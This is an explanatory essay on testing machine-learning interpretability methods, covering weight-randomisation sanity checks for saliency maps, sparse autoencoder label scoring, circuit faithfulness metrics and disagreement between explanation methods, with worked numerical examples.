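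### Scrambling the network's weights

A *saliency map* explains an image classifier's decision by scoring how much each pixel mattered. For a photograph of a bird, the map might highlight the head and the edge of the wing. There is usually no correct map to compare it with, and researchers often judged early methods by how convincing their maps looked.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that does not need a correct map to compare against. A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If a researcher replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer tell a junco from a bus, so a map that showed how it recognised juncos should change. This is an unusual metamorphic relation because it requires two outputs to differ.

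They ran the test in three ways:

- They randomised the layer nearest the output, then the layer before it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained, making a new map after each step.
- They randomised a single layer and left the others alone.
- They trained a second network on the same images with the labels shuffled. It could memorise those labels but could not learn any real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

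| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly | Passed |
| GradCAM | By using gradients in a late layer to find important regions | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Like the gradient, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | By multiplying the scores from GradCAM and Guided Backprop | Failed |
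| Gradient × input | By multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | By combining gradients for a series of images, from a blank one to the real one, and multiplying by the pixel's value | Mixed |

Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when all the network's weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network. A person who finds such a map convincing may just be recognising the object in the picture.

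A small example shows why two of the methods had mixed results. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −2, 4 and 1, gradient × input gives 0, 0, 4 and 1. If the random network's gradients are −1, 5, −3 and 2, it gives 0, 0, −3 and 2. The third pixel's score has changed sign. But black pixels score 0 whatever the gradients are, so a map that ignores signs highlights the last two pixels both times. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real maps, where the bird's shape remained visible while the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

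### How much does the randomisation test prove?

Later researchers agreed that an explanation should depend on the network, but argued that a good method can fail this test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Even a random network's output may depend mostly on the digit, so accurate maps of the trained and random networks could both highlight it.

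They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for the trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network learned to name only the first kind of object. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Both maps were accurate, so Guided Backprop passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

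Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising only the layers near the output leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map will show the lake as dark both before and after randomisation. This is a good objection to comparing methods by how much their maps change in the early steps of randomisation, but a weaker defence of maps that stay the same after every layer has been randomised.

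Binder and colleagues also show that a useless method can pass. A method that returned fresh random dots each time would get an almost perfect score, because its maps for the two networks would have nothing in common. Gradient maps may have done well partly because they are noisy. In a different test, the researchers covered the highest-scoring parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the plain gradient, reversing the earlier ranking.

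The randomisation test can therefore produce both false alarms and missed faults. Passing it shows little more than that the method is not an edge detector, and failing it is a good reason to try the method on a task like the espresso and the baboon, where the map should change.

### Changes that should make no difference

A network represents its activity as lists of numbers. An engineer can rotate the coordinates of those lists and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, so that the network gives exactly the same output as before for every input. Any measurement meant to describe what the network does should then also stay the same.

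In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) found that parallel analysis breaks this relation. The method estimates how many separate patterns a network's activity contains. It shuffles each column of the activity data independently, which destroys any connection between columns, and counts a pattern only if it is stronger than the patterns in the shuffled data.

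Suppose the activity has two columns that are always equal, each with a variance of 1. Together they form one pattern with a variance of 2. In a large sample, shuffling reduces the variance of the strongest pattern to about 1, so the method counts one pattern. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives the first column a variance of 2 and makes the second always 0. Shuffling does not change a column's variance, so the shuffled data also has a pattern with a variance of 2, and the method counts none.

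In one of Karasan's tests on real language models, rotation changed the count in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. Karasan used the counts to decide whether a retrieved document contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the typical comparison, rotation reversed 26% of those decisions, while repeating the analysis with new random shuffles reversed none. Because the relation is exact, the results before and after rotation should have matched. However, the relation applies only to claims about the network as a whole, because a claim about one coordinate may properly change when the coordinates do.

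### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activity of the trained Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on the activity of random versions of each model.

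A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to pick out words on which the feature was active. In many comparisons, especially with the larger networks, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The scoring did not pass everything, since scores fell almost to chance in a control where the researchers replaced every word's representation with fresh random noise.

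These labels could have been accurate. A random network still responds to the word "borzoi" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that word, and "the word borzoi" is then an accurate label. But the label describes the text, not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. The average label score did not show this difference.

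Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scores and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. A forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, relays replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. Their view is compatible with the paper's conclusion.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for many other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. They had deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised network and reporting how far the real result exceeds that baseline.

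In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. For each feature, an autoencoder stores a direction, the pattern of activity that the feature stands for. In one version, the directions started at random and could move only slightly during training. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It also did as well as the ordinary one (0.73 and 0.72) on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

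That version was only partly random, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction of length 1 could then have a component of 0.8 along its random start and 0.6 along something learned in training. The rest of the autoencoder trained freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The experiment shows that these scores barely distinguish an ordinary autoencoder from a heavily restricted one, but it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

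Another relation is that an autoencoder should generally get better as it trains. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six common quality measures and found that two got worse during training at some settings. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both.

### Removing a component

Researchers can test a causal explanation by checking what it predicts. If a circuit produces a behaviour, the behaviour should remain when they disable the rest of the network. A *faithfulness score* measures how much of the behaviour remains.

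The most studied circuit in a language model is one that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The network gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. The faithfulness score compares the circuit's preference for "Mary" with the full network's:

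faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's logit for Mary − circuit's logit for John) / (network's logit for Mary − network's logit for John)

Suppose the full network gives "Mary" 15 and "John" 11, a difference of 4, and the circuit alone gives them 12 and 8.5, a difference of 3.5. The score is 3.5/4, or 87.5%. A negative score means the circuit gives "John" the higher value, and a score above 100% means the circuit puts "Mary" further ahead of "John" than the full network does.

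Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

The main difficulty is that researchers cannot simply take a component out, because later components expect numbers from it. They have to supply a replacement:

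- Zeros, which remove everything the component contributed.
- The component's average activity over similar sentences, which removes only what varies between them.
- Its activity on another sentence, such as one with three different names.

If every sentence in the set calls for a name, replacing activations with their average preserves the information that a name comes next, while replacing them with zeros destroys it. The two methods therefore address different questions, both of them reasonable. Using averages tests how the network chooses between names. When zeros are used, the circuit must also include whatever tells the network to produce a name.

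This is true even of a network whose workings are known. In the compiled network that calculates the fraction of x's, one connection carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's activity with that from another input has no effect, but replacing it with zeros breaks the calculation. An earlier comparison had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, although the methods it tested swapped activity between inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to run the methods, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

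The way researchers average the scores also affects the result. Suppose the full network's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, which gives a score of 100%. But the scores for the individual sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the individual scores gave substantially higher results for the GPT-2 circuit. Some single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full network's difference is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. A circuit can therefore average near 100% and still match the network poorly on most sentences.

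Backup mechanisms cause a different problem, because they can hide a component's contribution. Suppose two components, h₁ and h₂, both calculate the sum of the inputs, and the network outputs the larger result. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. The researcher has to remove both to see the effect. Real language models sometimes compensate for a missing component in this way.

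A large effect from removing a component can also be misleading. Cutting the power to a computer stops its spreadsheet, but doesn't explain how the spreadsheet adds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing the components most often found in a task's circuits lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. But circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but varied between examples of that task. Researchers should therefore check that removing a circuit damages the behaviour it is supposed to explain and leaves other behaviours mostly intact.

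### When methods disagree

Comparing two methods is cheap, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists who use methods that score how much each input feature influenced a prediction. Of these, 84% said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their daily work. The researchers also developed ways to measure disagreement. Three of them compare the k most important features in each explanation:

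- *Feature agreement* is the proportion of these features that the two explanations share.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- *Sign agreement* counts it only if both explanations say it pushed the prediction in the same direction.

Suppose a bank calculates a risk score as 3 × missed payments + debt in thousands of euros, and a customer has one missed payment and a debt of €10,000. The gradient assigns 3 to missed payments and 1 to debt. Gradient × input assigns 3 to missed payments and 10 to debt. For the top two features (k = 2), feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, because both methods select the same features with the same signs. Rank agreement is 0, because the order is reversed.

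Both explanations are correct. The gradient shows that one more missed payment would raise the score more than another €1,000 of debt. Gradient × input shows that debt accounts for 10 of the customer's 13 points. Unlike a program and its pseudo-oracle, these two methods have different specifications, so the first step is to check whether they measure the same thing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that users have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust.

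Two methods that answer the same question can also disagree without either being wrong. In the network with two copies of the sum, h₁ alone reproduces every output, and so does h₂. One method may report h₁ as the circuit and another may report h₂, and both circuits would have a faithfulness score of 100%.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that such cases go well beyond duplicate components. They borrowed the idea of *identifiability* from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. They found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal calculations perfectly when the researchers intervened on those calculations, and a single algorithm could match different parts of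 the network's activity equally well.

Researchers can still reject a circuit that gives the wrong outputs, and new interventions may rule out some of the remaining candidates. But having several candidates undermines a researcher's claim to have found *the* circuit, unless the researcher has looked for alternatives or stated a reason to prefer one, such as simplicity. A researcher who only wants to predict the effects of editing the network may not need a unique explanation.

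Agreement between methods is often weak evidence that they are right, because many of them share the same mathematics. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network, DeepLIFT and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation give exactly the same scores as gradient × input. Matching maps from these three methods therefore count as one result, and all three methods give a black pixel a score of 0 whatever the network has learned.

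*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes a way to train networks so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. Such a network may be easier to explain, but because it was trained to produce agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Measures of an interpretability tool's quality can also disagree. When Chanin compared autoencoders with very different designs, the measures broadly agreed on which were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but for similar designs the correlation was only 0.08. Researchers usually want to compare similar designs, so a new one may look better only because of the measure they chose.

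### Explanations scored by a language model

People cannot check the labels of tens of thousands of features by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues introduced a way to automate the checking, which *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) summarises. GPT-4 generated an explanation of a neuron's activity from five passages on which the neuron was most active. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each word of new passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

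Suppose a feature is active on the word "borzoi" and half as active on "cat". Here are the predictions that a model might make from two possible labels:

| | The | borzoi | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Prediction from "dog breeds" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "pets" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

"Dog breeds" scores 0.88 and "pets" scores 0.92. Both scores are high, although "dog breeds" misses the cat. If the borzoi had chased a ball, both labels would have led to the same predictions and the same score. The scores can therefore distinguish two labels only if the test passages include cases where the labels lead to different predictions.

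Predicting a feature's activity on every word takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a simpler test in which the model only predicts whether the feature is active in a passage. For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activated it and 50 random ones that did not. A label that is too broad can easily score well on this test. If a feature responds only to borzois and two of the random passages mention other animals, the label "animals" still gives 98 right answers out of 100.

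A researcher can catch labels that are too broad by choosing some test passages because they fit the label, not because they activate the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) did this with 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, the researchers wrote sentences containing words that the explanation covered and checked whether the neuron responded. Testing the label "animals" this way would quickly produce a sentence about a horse, which would not activate the borzoi feature.

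The procedure affects the scores in other ways too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that "pipeline choices dominate" the variation in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts in the structure of the test data. For example, if the active word were always in the middle of a passage, a model could score well by choosing the middle word and ignoring the label.

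A low score is ambiguous as well. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that these scores depend on both the quality of the label and the interpretability of the feature. The feature may have no simple description, the first model may have failed to find one that exists, or the second model may have misunderstood a good label.

Repeating the test does not show whether its scores are right. Chanin ran one such measure five times on the same autoencoder and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Some of the other measures could be checked against artificial data with known features, but this one could not, because those features had no meaning that a label could describe.

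Even a perfect score shows only that the label predicts when a feature is active. The network may not use the feature, just as the random networks had accurately labelled features but no useful behaviour for them to explain. In a stricter test, the scoring model would predict how removing the feature changes the network's output. The test would have to specify what replaces the feature, because replacing it with zero or with an average can lead to different outputs.
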